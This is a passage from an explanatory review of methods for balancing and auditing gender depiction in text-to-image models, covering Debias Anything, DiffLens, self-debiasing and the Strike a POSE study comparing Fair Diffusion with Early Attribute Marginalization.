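| Strength ($\rho$) | Nurses | Farmers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 31.6 |
| 1.0 | 76.8 | 33.2 |
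| 1.5 | 53.2 | 39.2 |

Most of the change for farmers comes at the lowest strength, while nurses remain mostly women until the highest. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each occupation or accept uneven results. Na and colleagues also saw image quality decline at the higher strengths, though they don't measure by how much. The highest strength nearly balances the nurses but is also the most likely to damage the images.

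A subtler problem is that the score rewards each image for looking equally male and female, so the ideal image of a nurse would show an androgynous person. Fair Diffusion aims for half women and half men, whereas this method could reach a similar count with faces that a classifier labels more or less at random. Na and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on single images and doesn't enforce a gender split across a set.

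None of this balance came from safety guidance, because the nudity score was switched off and the gender score contains nothing about sexual content. Na and colleagues don't report how many women appear when the same two prompts are run with the nudity score alone, which would have tested Lee and colleagues' explanation for HEIM's result. They also didn't use both scores together, although adding them would be simple. Doing so might take too much memory, since their method needed 45 gigabytes for a batch of four images, compared with 13.5 for SLD, though lower-precision arithmetic halved the 45.

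### Balancing without labelled images

Many balancing methods need pictures already labelled by gender. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) replaces the labels with a pair of sentences, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". Software similar to CLIP turns each sentence into a set of numbers, and the difference between the two sets gives a direction from one gender to the other. A small extra network reads the image model's internal state while the picture is still noisy and predicts where the finished picture will fall along that direction. This network needs training once per image model, with no gender labels.

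The method works on a batch of images at a time. If the target is half women, the software assigns "woman" to the half of the batch that is already closest to it and "man" to the rest, then steers each image towards its assigned gender. It repeats the assignment at every step. This changes fewer images than assigning genders at random, as Fair Diffusion does. In one example, six images of doctors showed five men and one woman. The method left the woman unchanged and turned two of the men into women. Fair Diffusion would on average have tried to change three of the six, and could still have produced an uneven split.

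Steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced the average distance from an even gender split from 40 percentage points to 14, with 500 images for each of four occupations. According to d'Audiffret and colleagues, women made up 51% of the doctors and 57% of the firefighters after steering, but still 71% of the nurses and 77% of the receptionists. The firefighter figure is odd because it would mean steering overshot in an occupation that started out almost entirely male. The underlying score measures only the distance from an even split, not its direction, so 43% would fit it equally well.

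The result for nurses is easier to explain, because steering of this kind makes some of the model's existing pictures more likely, and Stable Diffusion hardly ever draws a male nurse. Methods that edit the model's internal features can go further. One of them, DiffLens, got within about 3 points of an even split on the same test, but it needs labelled images to find the features. It also did much worse on race than the method that uses only sentences, with an imbalance score of 0.401 compared with 0.195.

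Steering improved FID, the usual measure of image quality, from 120.1 to 113.8. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the reference pictures were balanced and a more balanced set of images will resemble them more closely. In a separate model that draws only faces, steering towards an even gender split made every face look straight at the camera. The team added a second term that favours unusual pictures, which restored some of the variety.

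In a model trained on celebrity photographs, steering the share of people with glasses also changed the share of women. Steering Stable Diffusion away from nudity could also change the share of women, because the model strongly associates nudity with women. A developer who checked only the nudity rate would miss this change.

The groups in this method are unlabelled, but someone still has to name them when writing the sentences. Another 2026 method, which d'Audiffret and colleagues call self-debiasing, doesn't need the names either, because it finds clusters in the model's own output and balances those. However, nobody can ask it for a particular share of women unless one of the clusters happens to correspond to women. Even when the groups are named, someone still has to decide what their shares should be. D'Audiffret and colleagues point out that a mechanism which can set a group's share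 to one half can also set it to zero.

### When equal numbers still look unequal

A textbook publisher could ask an image model for ten pictures of a male engineer and ten of a female engineer, and get ten men repairing machines and ten women smiling at the camera. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty and colleagues measured this kind of difference in how men and women are portrayed. They tested four models on 20 occupations, ranging from electricians to hairdressers. The prompts for each matched pair of images differed only in the word "man" or "woman".

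Most earlier audits checked features that researchers had chosen in advance, such as smiles. Chakraborty and colleagues instead had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe each image without mentioning gender, and grouped its phrases into 533 to 599 visual features per image model. They fixed the list before comparing women with men, so they couldn't choose features based on which ones showed a gap. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions about 800 images, the main differences were all in the same direction as with Gemini, although their sizes varied.

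In all four models, men were more often shown doing the job, while women were more often idle, posing or framed as a portrait. This gap appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation. The average age gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across the models, and in three of the four it was wider in better-paid jobs.

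Balancing the number of women wouldn't remove these differences. The team adapted Fair Diffusion to test whether existing tools could. For each occupation, they gave it four of the features that differed most between the genders and had it steer each gender away from its stereotype. They compared it with their own method, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), which averages the "man" and "woman" predictions in the early steps. The table shows how much of the occupation-related gap in posture, activity and objects remained, and how often the image showed the requested gender.

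| Model | Gap left by Fair Diffusion | Gap left by EAM | Requested gender, Fair Diffusion | Requested gender, EAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 129% | 38% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 71% | 28% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 105% | 42% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 88% | 40% | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Fair Diffusion made the gap larger in two of the four models because it reversed some differences instead of removing them. Opposite differences cancel out in a different score, which fell from 0.42 to 0.02 in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and made the result look almost perfect.

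The comparison is a little unfair to Fair Diffusion, which its creators tested mainly for changing who appears. Used that way, it might also help with depiction. It keeps most of the original composition, so a woman who replaces a male firefighter could appear in the same pose. When Chakraborty and colleagues edited pictures of men directly into pictures of women, only 2% to 5% of the gap remained. But the main test of Fair Diffusion used close-ups of faces, which show little of what a person is doing, so we can't tell from it whether the method helps with depiction.

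The gap that remains after applying EAM is partly noise. The measure adds up differences in either direction, so it stays above zero even when the two groups are treated alike, and for Stable Diffusion 2.0 the 38% is no more than chance would produce. EAM takes only about 20% more computation, but it is much less effective on features that form later in generation. Differences in expression, clothing and accessories shrank by only 13% to 28%, the age gap shrank by 29% to 40%, and women wore jewellery slightly more often than before.

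Safety guidance also narrows the gap between how often women and men are shown working. Women appeared at work more often in every model, by 3 to 10 percentage points, while men did so less often, by 2 to 6. A publisher who wants every engineer shown working, whatever their gender, would still have to say so in the prompt.
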